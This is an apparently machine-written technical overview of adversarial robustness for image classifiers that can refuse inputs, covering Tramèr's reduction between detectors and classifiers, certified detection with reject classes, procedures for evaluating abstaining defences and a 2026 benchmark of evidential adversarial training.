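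### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr starts with a selective classifier f whose robust error with rejection is β at distance ε. From it he builds a classifier g that always answers. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, g works as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts, return its label.
2. If f refuses, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any point x′ that f accepts, and return f(x′).
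3. If there is no such point, guess.

The standard robust error of g at distance ε/2 is then at most β. To see why, suppose f is robust on an image x with label y, meaning that f labels x correctly and either returns y or refuses at every point within ε of x. The attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, it returns y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f refuses x̂, the search will find a point that f accepts, because f accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of x̂.

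The search may find some other accepted point x′ instead of x. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, where f returns only y or a refusal. Since f accepts x′, it must label x′ as y. Therefore g is robust at ε/2 on every image where f is robust at ε. g's clean accuracy is also at least as high as f's, because g returns f's label whenever f answers.

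A one-dimensional example shows why the budget has to be halved. Let positions on a line stand for images, with the clean image at 0 and ε = 8. The selective classifier returns the right label up to 2, rejects everything between 2 and 9, and returns a wrong label from 9 onwards. An attacker with a budget of 4 can move the image to 4. The search then covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted points have the right label. If the budget were 5, the attacker could move the image to 5, and the search would cover 1 to 9 and might return the wrong label at 9.

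Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code has only the words 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one word into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer word.

The weak point of the construction is its search for an accepted point within ε/2. For a deep network, this is a non-convex optimisation problem that no known method is guaranteed to solve. Checking every candidate is infeasible. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image with a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine possible settings, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ combinations. PGD might find an accepted point, but the proof requires a search that succeeds whenever such a point exists. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the reduction is unlikely, at least with this approach.

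Known limits on ordinary classifiers that hold regardless of computing time carry over to selective ones. For some tasks, any classifier with a clean error of at most α provably has a robust error of at least β at distance ε. A selective classifier with the same clean error, counting refusals as errors, must then have a robust error with rejection of at least β at distance 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but that doesn't follow from the reduction.) Results showing only that a robust classifier is hard to compute don't carry over, because g, the ordinary classifier that the reduction constructs, may be hard to compute.

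### A plausibility test for published detectors

Researchers have studied robust classifiers for longer than robust detectors, and with stronger attacks, so they can better judge which classifier results are believable. The reduction lets them use this knowledge to judge a detector's claimed robustness at ε, by asking whether anyone has built a classifier that robust at ε/2.

Tramèr applied this test to the 14 detectors in his survey, and the claimed robustness of 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. For example, the CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 was claimed to have at least 75% robustness with rejection at an L2 budget of 2.9. By the reduction, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier known in 2022 reached only 30%.

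The table shows this case and four others. The claimed figures are lower bounds that Tramèr derived from each detector's reported error rates.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | ε | Claimed robustness at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
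| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

One claim fails even without the reduction. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that their MNIST detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9, while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. But this budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace a 4 with a real picture of a 9. A detector that accepts most clean images will accept most of these replacements too.

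The test depends on the assumption that extra computing time doesn't make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr gives some evidence for this assumption. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images. In one simplified problem, greater robustness provably requires more data, however much computation is available. The reduction needs no extra data, and g uses its unlimited computing time only when it classifies an input, after training has finished. Still, nobody has proved the assumption for natural images, and Tramèr cites artificial problems for which it is false.

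Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a detector is weak. Its designers may have made a breakthrough, but it would also be a breakthrough in robust classification, which none of the 12 papers claimed. The comparison also depends on the best classifiers of 2022, so later improvements could make some of the claims less surprising.

Passing the test proves even less. The detector of Roth and colleagues passed because its claimed 66% was below the best classifier's 79%, but an attack that copied a clean image's logits evaded it completely at the same budget of 8/255. The 7% implied by the detector of Yu and colleagues was only slightly above the 5% benchmark, but the later attack reduced its accuracy to below 1%.

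### The converse, and refusal near the boundary

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a classifier g has a standard robust error of β at distance ε/2. Tramèr builds a selective classifier that rejects an input if g gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns g's label. This classifier's robust error with rejection is at most β at the full distance ε.

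The proof uses the midpoint between the clean image x and the altered input x̂. If g is robust on x, it gives the right label y to every point within ε/2 of x, including the midpoint. If the selective classifier accepts x̂, then g gives a single label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, again including the midpoint. Since g gives the midpoint only one label, the accepted label must be y.

Tramèr states this converse for every distance, but it can fail for distances that have no midpoints. Suppose the distance is the number of changed pixels and ε is 1. A distance of ε/2 then allows no change, so the selective classifier never rejects an input, even if changing one pixel fools it. The usual L∞ and L2 distances do have midpoints.

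Unlike the original reduction, the converse lowers clean accuracy to the robust accuracy of g at ε/2, because the selective classifier rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary.

Refusing near the boundary is the rule that Laidlaw and Feizi had used for their baseline in 2019, and CPR is a later implementation of it. They let the refusal radius γ vary and worked out what each choice costs. Their formula uses the signed margin of a clean image, which is its distance to the decision boundary if the classifier labels it correctly, and minus that distance if not. Let F(r) be the share of clean images with a signed margin below r. Then

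R_nat = F(γ)

R_adv ≤ F(ε − γ)

A clean image counts as a natural error if the classifier mislabels it or if it lies within γ of the boundary. An accepted misclassification must lie more than γ past the boundary, so an attacker with a budget of ε can produce one only from an image that starts less than ε − γ from the boundary or already on the wrong side of it.

Their CIFAR-10 results give a rough check. The natural errors at γ = 0, 4/255 and 8/255 are estimates of F(0), F(4/255) and F(8/255), which give the bounds for ε = 8/255.

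| γ | Natural error | Estimated bound on adversarial error | Measured adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 37.1% | 37.1% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 50.3% | 22.9% | 11.7% |

In the first row, the measured error is slightly above the estimated bound. The defender's attack probably missed a few boundaries within 8/255, which made F(8/255) look too small. In the other two rows, the measured error is well below the bound. Some regions with a wrong label may be too thin to contain a point more than γ from a boundary, or the single attack used in these tests may have missed some errors.

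In these bounds, as γ rises from 0 to 8/255, adversarial error falls from 50.3% to 22.9% and natural error rises by the same amount, from 22.9% to 50.3%. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves more generally that, in a two-class problem, greater robustness worsens performance on unperturbed inputs, no matter how the designer chooses the region in which the classifier abstains.

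Some rejectors are still better than others. With λ = 2, Laidlaw and Feizi's trained network, CARL, had a natural error of 41.8% and an adversarial error of 20.1%. Interpolating between the last two rows of the table gives the baseline an adversarial error of about 23% at the same natural error, and the baseline was tested against only one attack, while CARL was tested against six.

### When refusals carry a charge

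These bounds ignore the cost of refusing a perturbed image. Chen and colleagues include it through the curve R(α), which charges for refusals within αε. They start with any classifier f* that always answers and refuse every input within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 then gives

R(α) ≤ standard robust error of f* at distance ε′

ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

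The two distances correspond to the attacker's two options. To force a refusal, the attacker moves the image by at most αε to a point within δε of the boundary, so the image must have started within (α + δ)ε of it. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must again move the image past the refusal region, which leaves (1 − δ)ε to reach the boundary. In both cases, f* either mislabels the clean image or changes its label within ε′. The theorem is stated for two classes, but the same argument works for any number.

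With α = 0 and δ = ½, ε′ is ε/2 and the theorem becomes Tramèr's converse. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with CPR, the refusal radius was about 1.4/255 and the budget was 8/255, so δ was about 0.18. If CPR used a perfect search instead of PGD, its robust error with rejection would be at most the base network's robust error at 6.6/255. Increasing the refusal radius to 4/255 would reduce the 6.6/255 in this bound to 4/255, but the system would then refuse many more clean images.

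Chen and colleagues give an example in which rejection removes the loss completely. Suppose f* labels every clean image correctly, every clean image lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary, and the selective classifier refuses inputs within ε/4 of the boundary. With ε = 8, a clean image might lie 6 units from the boundary, and the classifier refuses anything within 2 units of it. If the attacker heads straight for the boundary, the outcomes are as follows:

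| Size of perturbation | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | At least 2 units before the boundary | Right label, accepted |
| 4 to 6 | Less than 2 units before the boundary | Refused |
| 6 to 8 | Up to 2 units past the boundary | Refused |

The attacker can't get a wrong label accepted, because that takes a perturbation of more than 8 units, the full budget ε. Forcing a refusal takes more than 4 units, or ε/2. If refusals count as errors only when the perturbation is at most ε/2, the total robust loss is zero. Without rejection, every image between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary would count as a full error.

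The benefit shrinks if refusing larger perturbations is also penalized. Under the linear ramp, the penalty for refusing a perturbation of size ε/2 is 0.5, so an image exactly 3ε/4 from the boundary contributes 0.5 instead of 1. An image 1.1ε from the boundary is safe without rejection, but with rejection the attacker can force a refusal by moving it 0.85ε, which adds a penalty of 0.15. Whether rejection lowers the total penalty depends on how many images lie slightly less than ε from the boundary and how many lie slightly more. If every refusal has a penalty of 1, rejection can't help.

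### Certified detection

To implement these rules exactly, a defender would have to find every decision boundary within a given distance. Certified methods avoid that search by computing bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every perturbation within the budget, though these bounds may be looser than necessary.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, did this for a network with a reject class. For an image with true label y, and for each wrong class k, the certificate has to show that

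min over x̃ within ε of x of max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

where z_a is the logit of the reject class. In other words, at every permitted input, either the true class or the reject class scores at least as high as class k. If this holds for every wrong class, then, ties aside, the network can only return the right label or refuse.

The limits come from interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Each input colour value ranges from ε below its original value to ε above it. Suppose the input ranges for a layer with weights W and constants b have midpoints c and half-widths r. The output ranges then have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the layer replaces negative outputs with zero, the method also replaces any negative endpoint of a range with zero. The calculation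 takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Interval bound propagation often gives wider ranges than necessary because it treats values that vary together as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units compute the same number, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so an image can fail the test even though no attack on it exists.

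The reject class makes the last step harder. In an invented example, let h be a hidden value between 0 and 1, with these logits:

- True class: 2 − 3h
- Reject class: 3h − 1
- Wrong class: 0

The true class loses to the wrong class at h = 1, and the reject class loses to it at h = 0, but at every value of h at least one of them beats the wrong class. This is because their two logits always average 0.5, so the larger is always at least 0.5. In general, the method looks for the weighted average with the highest guaranteed minimum. This minimum is easy to calculate for any given weights, because it occurs when each hidden value is at whichever end of its range makes the average lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2021 method finds the best weights exactly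 by sorting and comparing a finite number of values.

Training uses the same limits. The loss has one term for clean images and one for the worst perturbed image under an ordinary robust classifier. A third term takes the smaller of two losses on a perturbed image, one for giving the right label and one for abstaining. The true worst case is too hard to compute, so training minimises upper bounds on these terms.

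On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified an error of at most 63.63% for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 67.92% for 16/255. The errors on clean images were 55.6% and 66.37%, so the network for the larger budget handled only about a third of clean images correctly. Adversarially trained networks without certificates usually label more than 80% of them correctly.

These figures are upper limits on the true error, while errors measured by attacks are lower limits. At 8/255, CPR's measured error of 43.3% is well below the certified 63.63%, but a stronger attack could raise it. At 16/255, the certified error of 67.92% is below the 78% to 83% that attacks found for CPR, although CPR's base networks were trained only for 8/255. Chen and colleagues attacked only a PGD-trained version of this design, so their results don't bear on the certificates.

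Tramèr found that certified results fit the factor of two closely. The best certified classifier in his comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and the certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. He considers this comparison less meaningful than the one for uncertified detectors, because a defender with unlimited computing time could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted input.

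A certified classifier also gives a practical version of the converse if it accepts an input only when it can certify that the label stays the same within ε/2. This needs no special training, but with the 39% classifier, it would also answer only about 39% of clean images correctly. The detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained for 8/255 answered about 44% of clean images correctly.

Baharlouei and colleagues extended the method to several reject classes, so that the network can use different ones for different kinds of adversarial image. An extra layer could merge these classes into one without changing any answer, but it would make the intervals looser. On a toy problem with 400 points, the network with two reject classes left 13 unverified, while a network with a single reject class and an extra layer left 21.

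Adding more reject classes didn't always help. Without a penalty on redundant classes, the best number on CIFAR-10 was four, and a shallow network with ten did worse than one with a single reject class because several of the ten caught the same images. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalizing reject classes that contribute too little. They report gains in certified accuracy of more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST over a single reject class. Verifying the shallow networks with β-CROWN, a tighter but slower method, raised certified accuracy by another one to two points. Under PGD on MNIST, the difference nearly disappeared, with attack success rates of 3.91% and 4.15%, so the extra classes may help more with proving robustness than with increasing it.

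### Guarantees under other assumptions

The reduction assumes a fixed selective classifier and an attacker limited by a known distance. Two groups have proved that rejection can achieve more when these assumptions change.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs, with no perturbation budget, but lets the defender see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to refuse. The defender first fits a classifier h to the training data, then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The defender refuses the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier is left.

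The method works because the correct labelling is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on many accepted inputs, the correct labelling would agree with h on the training data and disagree on many test inputs, so the search would have found it. The system also rejects few ordinary inputs, because classifiers that agree on the training data usually agree on new inputs from the same source.

For example, suppose the positive inputs form an interval on a line. The training data has positive examples from 2 to 5 and negative ones at 0 and 8, and h labels everything from 2 to 5 as positive. The interval from 2 to 7 fits the training data equally well, but it disagrees with h at 6. If an attacker submits 100 inputs and places 30 of them at 6, the two disagree on all 30, so the system refuses them. But if the attacker places only one input at 6, the disagreement may be too small to trigger a refusal,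 and the system may accept a wrong label.

The guarantee covers the share of errors in a batch, not every point around a given image. The refusals also depend on the batch, so g has no fixed detector to search, and adding the search points to the batch could change which inputs the system refuses. Tramèr proved that a robust detector implies a robust classifier, not that robust detectors are impossible, so even a fixed detector with such a guarantee would not contradict that result. The guarantee also needs far more examples than the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, and large image networks don't meet this condition.

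In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) study a different attacker, who can move an input's internal features any distance, but only within a random subspace with few dimensions. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, classifiers that can't abstain are provably vulnerable to this attacker, while a nearest-neighbour classifier that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can resist the attack.

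In the simplest case, an attacker can move an input any distance along a random line. If a flat boundary separates two classes, nearly every line crosses it, so the attacker can almost always change the label. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a threshold refuses any point that is more than some distance τ from every training example. The attacker can then get a wrong label accepted only if the line passes within τ of an example from another class. If that example is 10τ away, a random line in three dimensions has about a 0.5% chance of doing so. In ten dimensions, the chance is below one in a billion. The defence still needs well-separated classes and enough training examples near ordinary inputs, or it will refuse too many of those inputs.

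This result is consistent with the factor of two, even though rejection makes an otherwise hopeless problem manageable, because g needs to be given the points to search. If the defender knew the random line, g could search along it, find the accepted points near the original input and return their label. The classifiers in the impossibility result aren't given the line. With an ordinary perturbation budget, the points to search are known, because the permitted region has the same shape around every input. The guarantee also doesn't cover PGD, because an attacker who follows gradients doesn't move in random directions.

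## How to evaluate a defence that abstains

Few of these defences come with a proof, so most claims about them rest on failed attacks. Evaluators can follow a fixed series of steps to make it less likely that the attacks failed because they were too weak. Chen and colleagues followed most of these steps when they tested CPR and its competitors.

### The steps in order

1. State the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know the whole defence, including the threshold. If the defence is random, the evaluator should also say how often the attacker may resubmit an image. Without these details, a designer can dismiss any successful attack as breaking the rules. Testing a second, larger budget shows whether the defence works only for perturbations like those in its training.
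2. Fix the threshold on clean held-out images before running any attack, and use the same one throughout. Otherwise the defender can fit the threshold to the attack's results.
3. Write a loss for the exact rule by which the system accepts an input. A loss that leaves out part of the rule can lead the attack to errors that the system refuses. Evaluators can test a loss on a few invented outputs, to see whether accepted misclassifications score higher than refused inputs.
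4. Run several losses, each with several starting points and step sizes. A single run can get stuck at a local maximum or jump over a narrow region of accepted errors. For each loss, Chen and colleagues used 200 steps, five random starts, a start at the clean image and three step sizes.
5. Count an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it. A real attacker needs only one success, so reporting the best single attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.
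6. Report how many clean images the system refuses, next to its robust error. Some measures, such as adversarial error, give a perfect score to a system that refuses everything.

The fifth step requires testing every candidate image on the real defence. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on CPR that keeps only the wrong class with the highest value of log p_j(x) + log p_j(T(x)). Suppose the search for "dog" ends with probabilities of 0.95 at x and 0.42 at T(x), while the search for "deer" ends with 0.62 and 0.60. The dog image has the higher objective, −0.92 against −0.99. But if another class has a probability of 0.5 at T(x), CPR refuses the dog image, although it would have accepted the deer image.

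A comparison between defences also needs attacks of similar quality on each one. Designers who attack their own defence weakly and its competitors thoroughly will make their own look better. Chen and colleagues built all their attacks the same way, by raising or lowering the logarithm of a probability wherever an attack had to raise or lower the probability. To find accepted errors, they ran three attacks on CPR, their own defence, and two on each of the other defences that abstain, so the number of attacks did not favour CPR.

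### Why AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that needs no gradients. This works well for ordinary classifiers, but AutoAttack's method of saving computation causes problems when a classifier can abstain.

Standard AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its four attacks changes the predicted label. If the rejector refuses that altered image, the remaining attacks never try the original, although one of them might have found an error that the system accepts. AutoAttack also skips images that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation. Robust error with rejection already counts these images as errors, but adversarial error counts them only if the system accepts a wrong label. AutoAttack therefore misses cases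 where an attacker could raise the classifier's confidence in a refused error until the system accepts it.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks tend to produce inputs close to the decision boundary, where a classifier with a confidence threshold abstains. One looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the other is a random search that stops at the first wrong label. On SVHN, evaluating one CPR network with AutoAttack alone overstated its robustness by at least nine percentage points.

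An evaluator can correct most of this by changing the outputs that AutoAttack sees. For a confidence threshold θ above one half, the new outputs are

H_j = log p_j for each wrong class j

H_y = max( log p_y, log θ )

A wrong class now has the highest output exactly when the system would accept it. AutoAttack therefore counts a refusal as a correct answer and keeps attacking. With θ = 0.9, the probabilities (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) give outputs of (−0.11, −0.73, −0.73), so the true class, listed first, still has the highest output. The probabilities (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) give (−0.11, −0.05, −4.61), so the second class has the highest output and the attack has succeeded.

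For a classifier with a reject class, the evaluator replaces the true class's output, z_y, with max(z_y, z_a), where z_a is the reject class's output. The logit margin is then Laidlaw and Feizi's abstain loss. For a separate detector, the evaluator can use Carlini and Wagner's "detected" output in place of z_a. Both changes depend on the true label, which the evaluator knows. AutoAttack regroups images as it runs, so the simplest approach is to run it on one true class at a time.

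Even after this change, one of the four attacks gives the same score to a refused tie and an accepted error. This attack, the first version of PGD, uses the cross-entropy, which is 0.73 for both sets of probabilities above. The other three attacks score the two cases differently because they use differences between outputs. Even so, the modified AutoAttack should only supplement attacks designed for the defence, because it does not supply a missing gradient and is not tailored to the weaknesses of a particular rejector.

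### Thirteen defences and their designers' attacks

Most designers who publish a defence now attack it themselves, but neither a designer's adaptive attack nor peer review reliably detects a weak defence. In a 2020 review, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all of these had survived an adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 as useful examples, so the result doesn't show what share of published defences is weak.

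Of the few errors that recurred, the most common was needless complexity. Designers often gave their attack one loss term for each part of the defence, then added approximations for the parts without gradients. When such an attack fails, it is hard to tell which piece is at fault. Yu and colleagues, for example, used a four-term loss, which was replaced by a search along a straight line. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack that could work and adding to it only after finding out why it fails.

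In other cases, as with the designers' attack on the per-class detectors, the loss didn't match the goal. More steps don't help then, because the attack already optimizes its loss well without achieving the goal.

Some attacks also targeted a poor approximation of the defence, such as a differentiable version of a step count. Others were sound but stopped too soon. Ordinary PGD with more steps largely broke one of the 13 defences, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions.

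These errors are easy to make when you hope the attack will fail. A designer whose first attack fails has the result they wanted and little reason to look further, while an outsider would keep trying to make the attack work. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, so designers can't just reuse one that someone wrote for another defence.

### Checks on an attack that failed

The simplest way to check the attack is to increase its perturbation budget. If the budget covers the full range of colour values, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including a clean image of another class that the system accepts. Robust error with rejection must then be 100%. If the measured error levels off below that, the attack is faulty.

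A measured error that falls as the budget grows, as in the tests of RADAR, is another sign of a weak attack. An evaluator can prevent the fall by starting each search from the images that succeeded at the next smaller budget, but should check the uncorrected curve for this sign first.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six signs of a failed attack that a program can look for in the attack's record. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to a selective classifier.

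| Indicator | What it looks like when the classifier can abstain |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The acceptance term has a gradient of zero, for example because it uses the hard accept-or-refuse decision |
| Unstable predictions | The system accepts an image on one run and refuses it on the next |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an accepted misclassification but returned a different image |
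| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the last step |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools the classifier alone, or a simplified copy of the defence, but not the whole system |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation |

Each sign suggests a repair. For incomplete optimisation, the repair is to run more steps, and for silent success it is to check every step against the real defence. An oblivious attack that a rejector catches is a textbook transfer failure, and the repair is to attack the rejector as well. An attack can pass all six checks and still miss errors, for instance by settling at a local maximum on some images.

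A different kind of test checks whether the attack can find an error that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant one for each image. They keep the defended network up to its last hidden layer and replace the final layer with a small two-class classifier. They train this classifier to give one label to the clean image and to points well inside the budget, and the other label to at least one point near the edge of the budget. The modified network therefore has an adversarial example within the budget, and a sound attack should find one nearly every time. Such examples must also be rare enough that random guessing seldom finds one, or the test would be too easy.

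Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks that had broken those defences did pass the test.

If a defence has a detector, the detector must also accept the planted example. Passing this test doesn't show that the attack takes the detector into account, because the detector might accept every point nearby. A second version of the test reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find a planted example that the original detector would reject. An attack with a working acceptance term can pass both versions if the term's sign is flipped for the second, while an oblivious attack will tend to fail one of them.

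The test is harder to apply to a confidence threshold, because the confidence comes from the layer that the test replaces. An evaluator would have to set a new threshold for the two-class classifier and make sure the planted example exceeds it. Passing the test shows only that the attack can search through the network's hidden layers. The attack's loss for the real defence, which has ten classes and its own accept rule, could still be wrong.

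### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 illustrate what the full procedure can reveal. The next table shows the clean results beside robustness at a budget of 8/255. Robustness is again 100% minus the robust error with rejection. The third column is the share of clean images that each system answered, multiplied by its accuracy on those images.

| Defence | Clean images refused | Clean images answered correctly | Robustness |
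|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| Reject class | 2.1% | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 78.6% | 48.8% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 84.7% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 56.7% |
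| TRADES with CPR | 9.6% | 78.0% | 57.1% |

Confidence-calibrated training would rank near the top on clean images alone, but it did much worse than every other system under attack. It answered about as many clean images correctly as adversarial training without rejection, and 93.2% of its answers on them were right. The attacks succeeded on about two thirds of the images it had answered correctly, compared with about a quarter for TRADES with CPR.

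The confidence threshold added only 2.4 points of robustness to the adversarially trained network, while refusing 13% of clean images. The network would have mislabelled about half of the refused images. The rest made up roughly 7% of the images it would have labelled correctly, although Chen and colleagues had set the threshold to refuse 5% of such images in the validation set. For CPR on the same network, the figure was 5.1%. Evaluators should measure refusals again on the test images, because two systems with the same nominal rate can differ in practice.

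CPR is the only rejector in this table that brings a large gain, but it does so on small networks, and a better network can bring a larger gain without abstaining. In tests that Sournac and colleagues published in 2026, a larger network that refused no images reached 56.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, almost the same as the best CPR system.

The strongest classifiers without rejection do better still. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best ones could barely exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A year later, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% for a very large network that also trained on artificially generated images. As of 2026, robust accuracy without rejection is around 56% for medium-sized networks with conventional training and at least 74% for the best known networks. A new rejector's robustness figure means little unless it is reported with the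 same network's figure without the rejector.

### The benchmark of July 2026

Sournac and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare training methods under similar conditions. They trained models for every combination of seven methods, four kinds of data augmentation, two network architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds. The tests included clean images, attacked images and images with 15 ordinary kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths.

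However, the paper's own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), shared its learning rate and schedule with only one of the six competitors, a recent method called IKL-AT. IKL-AT is therefore the fairest comparison.

Their main measure of selective performance is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. At each threshold, it takes the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and mislabels, then averages over all coverages. Lower values are better. If e is the error rate without rejection and A is the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones, then

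AUGRC = ½e² + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

The first term depends only on accuracy and would remain even if every wrong answer ranked as less certain than every right one. The second term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. The following table splits the AUGRC in this way for four methods on CIFAR-10, using the larger network and basic augmentation. TRADES-AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. The last three columns are percentages.

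| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | ROC area, clean | ROC area, AutoAttack | Accuracy term | Ranking term | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |

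Sournac and colleagues conclude that some methods raise accuracy under attack while making the uncertainty ranking worse. For example, IKL-AT was 4.6 points more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but judged by ROC area, it ranked right and wrong answers worse on both clean and attacked images. Its AUGRC was also slightly worse, at 8.00 against 7.85, averaged over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations.

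But the AUGRC under attack does not show the same thing in this setting. Sournac and colleagues describe TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT as comparatively weak on it, yet in their table these two have the lowest, and so best, values of the six existing methods. The accuracy term is so much larger than the ranking term that a more accurate network can score better even if it ranks its answers worse.

### Evidential adversarial training

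EV-AT makes the network output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the numbers α₁, …, α_K, and the predicted probability of class i is αᵢ divided by their sum. With three classes, evidence of (7, 0, 0) gives α = (8, 1, 1) and probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With no evidence, each class has probability 1/3. The rejector refuses an input when the entropy of these probabilities is too high.

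The training loss is

L = L_EV(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′)

The first term trains the network to find evidence for the right class on the clean image and discourages evidence for the others. In the second term, α′ comes from a perturbed copy of the image, D measures the difference between the outputs for the two images, and β is a weight. PGD finds the perturbed copy by searching for the change that maximises D.

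We compare logarithms because they control both the label and the confidence. If no entry of log α changes by more than ρ, no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability can rise by at most 22%. The entropy also changes little, so the system accepts or refuses the image as before unless the image was already near the threshold. PGD finds a large change in the outputs but not necessarily the largest, so a small measured change does not guarantee that attacks will fail.

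On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy over clean and AutoAttack images, compared with 70.3% for TRADES-AWP, the best of the other methods. Its average AUGRC was 6.52, against 7.68. Most of the accuracy gain came from clean images, since EV-AT and IKL-AT both scored around 56% under AutoAttack.

The results also depend on weight perturbation, which EV-AT borrows from earlier work. Without it, EV-AT with AugMix augmentation had an average accuracy of 68.5% and an AUGRC of 8.21, about the same as ordinary adversarial training (67.8% and 7.93). On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, EV-AT did worse than IKL-AT under AutoAttack, with an accuracy of 27.8% against 30.8% and an AUGRC of 26.3 against 24.6.

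### No attack on the rejector

Sournac and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack and with PGD of 20 and 100 steps, none of which targeted the rejector. They did not test with the search used in EV-AT's training. That search may not have mattered much in training, since the average AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38, when they replaced it with an ordinary cross-entropy attack.

The ROC areas in the table suggest that AutoAttack barely tested the rejectors. For all four methods, wrong answers were easier to recognise under attack than on clean images. An attack on the rejector should make them harder to recognise, as Galil and El-Yaniv's did. A likely cause is that AutoAttack, in its standard form, returns the original image when it can't flip the label. The right answers in the test would then come from unaltered images that are easy for the network, and a rejector can readily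 tell these from altered images near a boundary.

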